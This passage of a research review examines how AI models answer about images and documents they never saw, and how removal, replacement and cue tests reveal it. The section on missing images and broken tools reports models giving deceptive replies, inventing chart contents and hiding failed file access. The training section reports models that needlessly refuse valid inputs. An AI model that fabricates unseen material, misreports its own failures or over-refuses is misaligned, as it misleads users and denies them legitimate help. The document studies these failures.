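| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% → 25% | 49% → 31% | 55% → 35% |

Cues and prior knowledge still account for a lot, but Gemini 3 Pro's corrected scores are only about a quarter to a third. The correction would matter less for a benchmark with a score near 99%, because images that hardly raise accuracy contribute little whatever the chance level.

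The same figures conflict with one of the study's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts without images come from a later part of the study and may be from a separate run, but Asadi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

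Press coverage repeated the uncorrected numbers. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reported that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of performance. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, concluded that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. That conclusion goes well beyond the findings of the researchers, who explicitly say they are not claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

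### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Asadi and colleagues beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions with a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 that had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The comparison favors the model, because it was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style and the radiologists presumably had no such practice. But the model never saw the X-rays, so its score can't measure an ability to read them. Like the results from hypothesis-only classifiers, the score shows that the answers are partly predictable from the text. The model's written explanations were also sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

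Gemini 3 Pro also answered more questions correctly without images when its instructions included the sentence "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset." The result was similar for MedXpertQA-MM. The dataset's name contains no information about cells or patients and is the same for every question, so it probably helps the model draw on something it learned in training, either the habits of the people who wrote the questions or some of the questions themselves. Asadi and colleagues think both play a part. All six of their standard prompts named the dataset, so this cue also contributed to the mirage scores.

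GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the researchers told it that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess ("guess mode") than when they removed the image without telling it. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23, higher with it in 5 and the same in 2. If the warning made no difference, a split as uneven as 23 to 5 would have a probability of about 0.001.

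Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when it treats its answer as a guess. Their experiment does not isolate that explanation, because the extra instruction also required GPT-5.1 to write down its reason for the answer and came right after a prompt to answer from the image. Either could have changed the accuracy. A control that kept the request for a reason but dropped the warning would help to separate the warning's effect from the others.

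People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it. Whichever of the explanations above is right, if models do better when nobody mentions the missing image, this check will miss questions that they can answer from the text.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which deletes questions that models can answer without the images. On MicroVQA it worked as follows:

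1. Each model answered all 1,042 questions without images. GPT-5.1 got 456 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335.
2. The researchers deleted every question that at least one of the three had got right. This removed 802 questions and left 240.
3. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, then deletes whatever else that model can answer. The researchers skipped it.
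4. The models answered the remaining 240 questions with the images. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63.5% to 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%.

B-Clean deleted some questions only because a model guessed correctly. With five options, a model that picks at random misses a question 80% of the time. Three such models guessing independently would all miss it 51% of the time (0.8³), so at least one would get it right 49% of the time. B-Clean would therefore delete about 510 of the 1,042 questions even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Cues and prior knowledge clearly mattered too, since GPT-5.1 got 456 questions right and random guessing would have given it about 208. But because some deletions came from lucky guesses, the 77% of questions that B-Clean removed is not an estimate of how many a model can work out without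 the image.

The procedure also deleted many questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with the images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. It answered just 37 of the 240 surviving questions correctly, so at least 148 of those 185 were deleted, because one of the Gemini models had got them right without the image. By the same arithmetic, B-Clean deleted at least 326 questions that Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly only with the image.

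GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is lower than the 20% expected from picking at random. Part of the gap may be chance. GPT-5.1 got 37 answers right where guessing would average 48, and a guesser would do that badly about one time in twenty. The selection of questions probably also lowered the score, because GPT-5.1 had already got every surviving question wrong. If the wording led it to a wrong option and the image did not change its answer, it would repeat the mistake. A model that did this on half of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 10%. The 15.4% is therefore not a clean measure of how well GPT-5.1 can read microscope images.

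The MMMU-Pro results point the other way. B-Clean left 428 questions, all of which the three models had got wrong without images. With the images, the models got 67% to 73% of these questions right. Random guessing would give about 25%, so these scores are hard to explain unless the models used the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on the surviving questions (68.2%) as on the full benchmark (68.0%).

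A stricter filter could test each question several times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and delete it only if the same model is right every time. A random guesser has a 20% chance of getting a five-option question right once, but only a 0.8% chance of getting it right three times in a row. The stricter filter would keep more of the questions where the image matters, though it would also keep some that a model can partly work out from the text. Asadi and colleagues warn that scores after B-Clean are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

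### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI has run removal tests on its own models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, the company's previous leading reasoning model. One test removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Another gave the models browsing tasks with broken tools. For these tests and for coding tasks with obstacles, the table shows the share of replies that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The last row shows how often the models abstained when they should have on a separate benchmark, AbstentionBench.

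| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when it should have (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI trained the newer model, gpt-5-thinking, for these situations by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. In some tasks, tools were switched off or returned errors. In others, OpenAI had removed something essential from the user's request. Its example of this problem is a question about a missing image.

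The training therefore resembled the tests on which the model improved most. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, including vague ones and ones with false premises. On that benchmark, gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain nearly half the time. The model may have learned to recognise particular kinds of missing input more than to check in general whether it has what it needs.

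The 9% is also hard to reconcile with Phantom-0, where Asadi and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models that described absent images most of the time. The two tests used different questions and prompts. A question about a particular line in a chart may make a missing image more obvious than "What is the common name of this plant?" The judges also applied different rules, since OpenAI was looking for deception and Asadi and colleagues for any failure to express doubt. Neither publication explains the difference in results. To learn how a model will behave when an upload fails, a developer would need to test it with the actual product's prompts and file formats.

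OpenAI has since run deception tests on prompts meant to represent ordinary use, as reported in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The card adds two behaviours OpenAI had seen in an earlier model, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. These tests estimate how often a problem occurs in practice, whereas a removal test measures what happens once the material is missing. If uploads fail in one conversation out of a thousand, inventing the contents every time would add only 0.1 percentage points to a model's overall rate of deception.

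The closest equivalent for documents is the experiment by Guo and colleagues in which agents could not open the attached file and failed to report this 62.5% of the time on average. Those agents had more evidence of the problem than a model that receives a question with no image, because their tools visibly failed. A scanned PDF with no text layer may produce no error. A thorough test of document uploads should therefore include several failures: no attachment, an attachment that the message lists but that never arrives, a file that opens but contains no text, and a tool that returns an error. The effect of "Number of attachments: 1" suggests that a model can pass the first of these tests and fail the second.

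### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to object to a missing image. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. A model that makes the best use of the image is left with an uncertainty of H(A|Q, V) about the answer, and one that makes the best use of the question alone is left with H(A|Q). The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference,

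H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V) = I(A; V|Q),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, that the image always settles the answer, and that the wording predicts it 95% of the time. Ignoring the image then costs 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave nothing away. The more predictable the questions are, the less a model gains by learning to look.

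Second, if every training question comes with the right image, no example shows the model what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that when the image is missing, the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually comes with such questions. They assume this in their mathematics and do not prove it. It would explain the invented diseases, since people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong.

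Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language to distinguish the right image for each question from wrong ones. The second shows the model each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three.

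They applied this to ten models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. In a test of 1,000 new questions, the models gave mirage answers for 45–88% of the blank and wrong images before training and 3–18% afterwards. The judge here was given a caption of the image the model had received, so it could recognise a reply that accurately described the wrong image. It counted such a reply as honest unless it also claimed to see what the question was about.

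Mirage answers to blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, which people also find hard to judge. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images.

The blank and wrong images in the training data seem to have caused most of the drop in mirage answers. General training in refusal did not have the same effect, and neither did adding wrong images that were especially hard to tell from the right one. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with only the exact contrast between images that their theory recommends, it gave almost as many mirage answers as before. OpenAI's results fit this pattern, since it also trained its model on requests with something missing.

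However, the trained models sometimes refuse to answer when nothing is wrong with the image. In four runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the refusal rate on valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests have a missing or wrong image, and that training cuts the rate of mirage answers to those requests from 60% to 10%. Training would prevent 5 mirage answers, but the model would also refuse about 35 requests with good images with the best of the four seeds, and about 250 with the worst. Users can at least see a needless refusal and try again. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer would do. A hospital might well accept 35 refusals to prevent 5 false reports, but a 25% refusal rate would probably lead people to switch to another product.

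An alternative is to leave the model as it is and check its input. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, older model that scores how well an image matches a text. If the question and the image do not seem to belong together, the system withholds the answer. In tests of 14 models on 19,004 samples, mirage rates were between 57% and 75% without the check. The image check alone cut the rate to 7.5%, and combining it with other signals gave rates of about 6% to 7%. But it correctly sorted inputs into related, unrelated and blank or noisy images only 83.5% of the time, or up to 88.4% with the other signals, so it also makes mistakes about valid images.

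A third approach runs a removal test every time the system is used. In a companion study of a system for diagnosing heart disease, some of the same Stanford researchers had a coordinating program ask each specialist model rephrased questions and compare its replies with those it gave without the image. According to Asadi and colleagues, this reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. The comparison is harder to interpret when the patient is healthy, because a model that outputs "normal" both with and without the scan has not necessarily ignored the scan.

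### When the material is present

A system that can answer without the material may still use it when it is there. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, compared several systems on the same 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that saw only the text got 55.3% right, beating two of the systems that had the X-rays. One system answered "yes" whatever the image showed. But four systems did use the X-rays, which the researchers established by changing the images rather than removing them.

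The overall pattern of a system's answers can stay the same when the material is removed, even if the system uses the material. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. A model that diagnoses every patient correctly when it has X-rays, and says "pneumonia" at random for half of them when it has none, produces the same totals both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that similar patterns with and without the image could be a warning sign, and that a system whose outputs do not shift when the image disappears is by definition not using it. The second claim is true of individual answers but not of totals.

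Even comparing individual answers doesn't always show whether a system used the required material. If it says "revenue fell" both with and without the report, it may have relied on the file name both times, or it may have guessed without the report and read it when it was available. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models' internal activations, explains that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model that had the image relied on it, so the study uses a comparison of replies with and without the image as a stand-in.

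The opposite result is also easy to overinterpret. A system that says "there is no file attached" when there is none has shown only that it can detect a missing file. When a file is attached, the system might still answer from the file name, regardless of the contents. Training on blank images alone could produce such a system, so Ahmed and colleagues also trained and tested with real images that did not belong to the question.

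## Tests that change the material and keep the cues

A system can pass every removal test and still ignore the files it does receive. Replacement tests check for this by giving the system a readable file whose contents contradict the cues.

### The revenue file, step by step

Suppose that the body of "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf" shows revenue falling by 5%, from $4,000 million to $3,800 million. The test has four steps:

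1. The tester edits the body so that revenue rises by 2.3%, to $4,092 million, and updates every sentence, table and total that depends on this figure.
2. The tester keeps the file name, the title and the wording of the question, even where they mention a decline.
3. The system answers the question about the original file and the edited file in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot influence the other.
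4. The tester sorts the answers about the edited file into four groups. "Revenue rose 2.3%" follows the body, and "revenue fell" follows the cue. "The file name mentions a decline, but the report shows a 2.3% rise" reports the conflict. Everything else, such as a wrong figure or an abstention, counts as neither.

In a reply such as "revenue fell 2.3%", the number comes from the body and the direction comes from the name. The tester should score direction and size separately to catch such mixtures.

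Suppose the tester does this with 200 reports, and the system describes 180 of the originals correctly. On the edited versions of those 180, the system might follow the body 117 times (65%), follow the cue 36 times (20%), report the conflict 18 times (10%) and do something else 9 times (5%).

The tester also needs the results for the original files. A system that cannot read a scanned table will often misreport the edited file, but the name may not be the cause. A system that describes every company as growing would seem to follow the body every time. Both systems would do badly on the originals. The clearest sign that a system read both files is a report of a 5% fall for the original and a 2.3% rise for the edited one, since neither figure appears in the name.

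*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) applies a similar scheme to altered images. It classifies each answer as correct, as matching the object's normal appearance, or as other, and it also tests models on the original images. Many of the wrong answers about altered images described the normal object. Showing a model the original alongside the altered image did not reliably prevent these errors.

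### Swapping one fact

The simplest replacement changes a single name, date or number. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this by replacing every mention of the answer in a passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one example, they changed a passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany".

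Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap. Models trained on one dataset gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on another up to 75%. The study's "memorization ratio" is the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substitute answers combined. This ratio rose from under 15% for models with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for models with 11 billion, on questions like those in the training data. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

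The ratio leaves out replies that report the conflict and replies that neither report it nor follow the cue or the body. In the invented example above, the ratio would be 36/(36 + 117), or 24%. A system that follows the cue 2% of the time, follows the body 6% of the time and otherwise abstains would score almost the same, 25%. An audit should therefore give the rates of all four kinds of reply.

Random swaps can produce absurd passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a case in which "Heartbreak Hotel" became the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. It also tested substitutes that would be right at another time or under another reading of the question. Even sensible swaps can make a passage harder to follow. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the graders picked out the substituted answer in 82% of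 the altered passages, compared with 91% for the right answer in the originals. The edits may therefore have caused some of the models' errors.

An inconsistent edit can penalise a system for reading carefully. If the tester changes the text of the report but not its table, a system that relies on the table will answer "fell", and the tester will record this as following the file name. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests of AI systems on the annual reports of twelve US companies. The experimenters wrote a paragraph about a risk, such as a legal settlement, checked it against the whole filing, and discarded it if making it true would have required a change anywhere else. The revenue edit would fail this rule, because revenue affects profit, margins and much of the commentary. To keep the report consistent with a single edit, a tester could instead ask about a fact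 that the report mentions only once.

The kind of change also affects what a test can show. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of false financial news, requires altered figures to stay plausible and keep the direction of the original change. Under those rules, the 5% fall might become a 3% fall. That edit would show whether a system took the size of the fall from the body, but not whether it took the direction from the name.

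*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes maths problems that a model already answers correctly and makes two versions of each, one with a single number changed and one that is only reworded, as a harmless comparison. Longpre and colleagues also tested a harmless edit, replacing names with equivalents, for example "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". The models still gave a third answer, neither the original name nor its equivalent, at least 15% of the time.

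### Exchanging whole documents

A tester can avoid inconsistent figures by swapping the bodies of two real reports. For example, the third-quarter file could contain the same company's second-quarter report, in which revenue rose. The figures then agree with one another, but the two reports also differ in dates, products and length. A system may rightly reply that the user has attached the wrong quarter, and the tester should count this as reporting the conflict. If the company published both reports, the system may also know them from training.

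The two documents have to be similar enough that each contains an answer to the question. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of storing a document in add-on model weights, includes a swap that pairs each question with a random passage from another example. That passage usually doesn't contain an answer, so the swap is closer to a removal test, like the wrong-film test in which a model still got 19% of questions right.

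The same paper also compares two copies of a passage that differ in one fact. In each copy, a different made-up name, number or date replaces the original, so signs of editing are unlikely to explain a difference between the answers.

Signs of editing are a problem when only one version has them. A number in a slightly different font, for example, could lead a system to distrust the revenue report. Saving both versions with the same software would remove some of these traces. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does the equivalent for pictures by having an image generator redraw the unaltered ones too, so that both versions come from the same source.

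*Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests whether models notice edits to famous images. Swapping in a celebrity changed a median of 4.8% of the pixels outside the edited region, compared with 0.6% for erasing someone. Models might therefore have noticed swaps more often than erasures because swaps left more traces. After a statistical adjustment for the size of these changes, all 17 models were still more likely to notice swaps, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

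### Inventing the facts

If a report describes a real company, a system that answers "fell" may have remembered the company's results. Inventing the company removes this possibility only if the invention is thorough. *NeoQA* (2025), a test built on made-up news, warns that a language model asked to invent a series of events may retell real ones under new names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that places and words from published fiction have probably appeared in training data. The questions need the same care, and the instructions for writing *FictionalQA* (2025) ask for ones that nobody could answer by reasoning from real-world knowledge. *Encode Once, Answer Many* directly checks that the model answers at chance level without the passage.

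In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared real and invented documents on a larger scale. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, dates and numbers. Written rules kept each version consistent, so if an article says that fourteen casualties included nine injured and five dead, for example, the new numbers also have to add up. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names did not already exist. The work took about two hours per article, and people corrected almost half of the questions and answers that an AI agent had drafted.

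All nine models tested were less accurate on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Yet when the models got one of these questions wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text in some way other than supplying the answer. A drop in accuracy on fictitious versions therefore doesn't by itself show that a system had been answering questions about the real ones from memory.

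The low rate of real-world answers is weaker evidence of how models behave when cues remain, because Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names in the questions as well as in the articles. A model reading about an invented space programme therefore had few cues pointing to Apollo. In another experiment, they replaced only some of the names and numbers, leaving familiar names next to false claims. Accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-altered document seems to be harder because it contradicts what the model learned in training about the familiar names that remain.

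A replacement test can combine an invented fact with an ordinary cue. The tester could invent a company, write a report in which its revenue rises by 2.3%, and name the file "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf". If the system often says that revenue fell, but not when the same report has a neutral name, the file name is the likely reason.

### Small edits that models silently undo

A system can miss small edits by reading what it expects to see. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* using transcription, which requires reading every character on the page. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, then asked 15 systems to extract the text from images of the pages. They scrambled the letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replaced letters in others with similar-looking ones ("stsndord") and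 turned others into random strings. The altered words were fully legible, so a faithful system could copy them.

On the English pages, the word error rate of traditional text-recognition software rose by less than 0.8 percentage points, compared with up to 6.9 points for general-purpose models that read images. The increase varied widely among these models and was at most 0.23 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

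Sometimes a model restored the original word, writing "problem" where the page said "prbolem". Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, did this for roughly 1% of the scrambled words. It got about 4% of them wrong, and 31% of those errors were restorations. The study calls the 31% a rewriting rate and describes such rates as shares of the altered words, but it must be a share of the errors, because the categories add up to 100% and include no correct transcriptions.

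When Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked the same model to read that word, the model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters. It never restored a random string, which gives no hint of the original word. The model restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

In another 3.8% to 4.0% of cases, the model gave an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. For example, it answered "innovation" when the altered word was "Leonardo" in an article about disruptive innovation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on such words when it cannot read the highlighted one. But the model also gave an unrelated word in 2.8% of cases on the original pages, so the edits may account for only about one percentage point of these errors. In other cases, the model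 may have failed to find the highlighted word.

The edits also raised the model's error rate in transcribing unaltered words, from 0.40% on the original pages to 2.93% on pages with scrambled words. A tester who checked only the edited words would miss these errors.

These pages were artificial, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports silent corrections in real historical documents from Uruguay. One model corrected the misspelling "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but left "permamentes" unchanged. A traditional text-recognition program reproduced the misspellings. Silent corrections would make a transcript unreliable for a historian studying the writer's spelling.

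### Contradicting what current models know

Current models usually accept a short document that contradicts them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

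In another condition, each model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the contradicting sentence, and the models followed the sentence less often. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 only 53.4%. Researchers who run a replacement test by asking about the original and edited files in one conversation could therefore mistake the effect of an earlier answer for reliance on a cue. The rate also varied with how well known the subject was, from 95.3% for Claude on the most obscure subjects to 71.7% on the most famous.

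Jeripity Venkata argues that Longpre and colleagues found more resistance because swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the old answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare swapped passages with fluently written ones, and the models had also changed a lot since 2021.

The near-perfect scores may not carry over to long documents, because the answer was in a single sentence next to the question. In Du and Tang (2025), *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, six models answered 432 questions about figures in US company filings. They were right 47.2% of the time when a keyword search chose the passages and 99.5% when they received exactly the relevant text. Supplying the right text still helped in a further test that changed the target values and left the original ones in the material as decoys. When a system misreports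 an edited filing, the tester should therefore check whether the model received the edited passage.

Models also have more trouble when they must draw a conclusion from a passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on passages that agreed with their beliefs, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Contradictions made little difference when a model only had to copy out a sentence, but they lowered every model's score when it had to answer a question from the passage, even though the instructions were to rely solely on the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its beliefs.

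### When a model has good reason to distrust the document

The main objection to replacement tests is that a model may reject an edited document because it has read the document and judged it wrong. An analyst who remembers that a company's revenue fell by 5% would also doubt a PDF that shows a rise, and would be right to, since the tester made the rise up. On this view, the test penalises models for what they know and rewards gullible ones that accept every edited report and would also accept a forged one.

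The objection has some support. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with nonsensical ones, they acknowledged that a model might reasonably discount the passage. In Jeripity Venkata's study, one of the sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of Rand Paul, a living US senator. Rejecting that sentence is not proxy substitution. But only a minority of the rejected sentences were this implausible, and most contradicted correct answers the model had given without a document.

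The tester can classify some answers from their wording alone. "The report shows a 2.3% rise, but I believe revenue fell" openly disagrees with the source, so the tester should count it as reporting the conflict. If the model writes only "revenue fell", it might have relied on the file name, recalled the company's results without reading the report, or read the report and rejected its figure. To fix the problem, a developer needs to know which of these happened.

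Invented facts help because the system has no memory of the true answer to weigh against the report. The invented figures still have to be believable, because a system could question a report in which an invented company closes all its shops and doubles its sales.

Explicit instructions make it harder to justify departing from the document without saying so. Every item in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers based on long documents, tells the model to use only the supplied text. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, they followed its false claim almost every time. When the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the claim 6% to 71% of the time. So the models could read the claim in both conditions, and the instructions largely determined whether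 they used it.

Instructions do not always work so well, as the 31-point gap in the study by Sun and colleagues shows, and they can have side effects. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy errors exactly, scrambling added 1.07 points to its word error rate instead of 2.04, but its error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Its error rate on scrambled pages still fell, from about 2.3% to 1.7%. The tester should run the test both with a strict instruction and with the wording that users see, because a model that behaves well under the first may not do so under the second.

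It also helps to measure what the model knows before showing it the document. Sun and colleagues counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave the same answer to several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternatives. Without this step, a tester may assume that the document contradicts a belief the model doesn't have. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so for many questions they had no correct answer for a document to contradict.

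When models were reminded of their earlier answers, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had previously got wrong but only 57% of those it had got right, as one would expect if knowledge caused the resistance. GPT-5.5 followed it about 98% of the time in both groups. How settled a fact is may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises experiments in which models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for questions about quarterly revenue, where the newest document matters most.

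A tester can combine these methods. Suppose a system follows the misleading file name for 30% of reports from companies whose results it has memorized, and for 22% of believable reports from invented companies. Memorized results cannot explain the 22%. They might explain the other 8 points, but the two sets of reports could also differ in difficulty. If the 22% barely changes when the tester strictly instructs the system to answer from the report, distrust of the report probably does not explain most of it.

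The tester can also vary how believable the edit is. A system that weighs the report against its knowledge should reject a 2,300% rise more often than a 2.3% rise, whereas one that copies the direction from the file name should answer "fell" equally often for both. GPT-5.2 was sensitive to plausibility when Sun and colleagues told it to rely on its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

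Finally, a system that disbelieves a report must have read it, so the tester can ask in one question for both the figure in the report and the system's own view of what happened. "The report gives a 2.3% rise, but I doubt it" is consistent with distrust. If the system says the report shows a 5% fall, it has either failed to read the figure or misreported it, and distrust does not justify either error.

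## Tests that change the file names, labels and other cues

In a cue test, the tester keeps the document's contents the same and changes its file name, labels or other cues. If the report in "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf" shows a 5% fall, that is the right answer under any file name. If a system's answers change with the name by more than they vary from run to run, the system is relying at least partly on the name.

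### Neutral, misleading and absent names

Replacing the original file name with a neutral one, such as "doc_0417.pdf", shows how much the original name was helping. The tester can also use a misleading name that contradicts the body, such as "2025_Q3_revenue_growth.pdf". If accuracy is lower with the misleading name than with the neutral one, the name sometimes overrides the body. Sending the body with no name shows whether the system needs a name to work normally.

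Removing the file name and replacing it with a neutral one, such as "doc_0417.pdf", both take away any hint about revenue, but the results can differ because a system can react to the form of its input as well as the content. The chat apps did this when Asadi and colleagues added a line that listed an attachment. If a product always sends a file name, a message without one is unfamiliar, and a drop in accuracy might come from that. A neutral name keeps the usual form, but a model could still read "0417" as 17 April or April 2017, so it is safer to give each file a random number and repeat the test with different ones.

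Each misleading name has to contradict the contents of its own file. Shuffling the existing names among the files is easier, but it leaves many names correct. If 70% of the reports show a fall, a shuffled name matches the direction in its new file about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the test will greatly underestimate the system's reliance on names.

Before changing any cues, the tester should check what the software sends to the model. Some software sends only the extracted text, so renaming the file has no effect. Other software also sends the title stored in the PDF's properties, which renaming the file doesn't change. A tester who overlooked that title could wrongly conclude that the system ignores cues.

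### Predicting the answers from the cues alone

A cue-only baseline shows whether the cues alone predict the answer, which is worth knowing before faulting a model for using them. For the revenue reports, the tester could collect a few hundred file names, train a simple classifier to predict "rose" or "fell" from the words in them, and score it on names it has not seen. All the reports from one company should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to associate a particular retailer's name with "fell" and use that to label its other reports. Repeating the procedure with the names shuffled across reports shows what score to expect by chance.

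*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* applies this method to medical images. The models it examines receive an image and a short caption, and must outline the diseased area, or lesion. A typical caption for a colonoscopy image reads "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". A program chose the size word by measuring the correct outline, writing "small" if the lesion covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" from 8% to 30%, and "large" above that. The caption therefore gave the model part of the answer it had to find in the image.

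The researchers trained a regression to predict the area of each lesion, on a logarithmic scale, from the words and word pairs in its caption. They measured its success with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the regression) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

For Kvasir-SEG, a collection of colonoscopy images, R² was 0.77 on the training captions and 0.70 on the test captions. It was between 0.54 and 0.77 on six of the seven test sets, and no higher than 0 with shuffled captions. The test set that scored 0.77 consisted of chest X-rays, and human annotators had written its captions and checked them against the correct outlines, so captions can leak the answer even when no program copies it from the answer key.

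Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeToM*, ran a similar check on a benchmark in which the model must decide whether an observation justifies a new belief. In one item, a character called Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to change her mind, but seeing a carton of almond milk nearby is not enough.

Chan and colleagues took 1,489 observations, of which 1,012 justified a new belief and 477 were relevant but insufficient. They then tried to predict which group each observation belonged to without using the story or the character's original belief. A predictor given only the source dataset, the sense involved (such as sight or smell) and the length of the sentence reached a balanced accuracy of 60.7%. One given the wording of the observation reached 67.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so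 guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because always predicting "justified" would score 68%.

The 60.7% is the clearer sign of a leak, since the length of a sentence should not determine whether the evidence in it is sufficient. The wording of the observation is part of the required material, so some of the 67.8% may come from real differences in the strength of the evidence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor cannot separate these differences from accidental habits of phrasing, and they caution that the result does not establish whether language models exploit the wording.

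When two language models were given the observations without the story or the original belief, their accuracy in judging whether the belief should change fell by 30 points for MiniMax-M2.5 and 20 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Their accuracy evidently depended on the context, but they may still have relied partly on phrasing when they had it.

### Predicting the model instead of the answer

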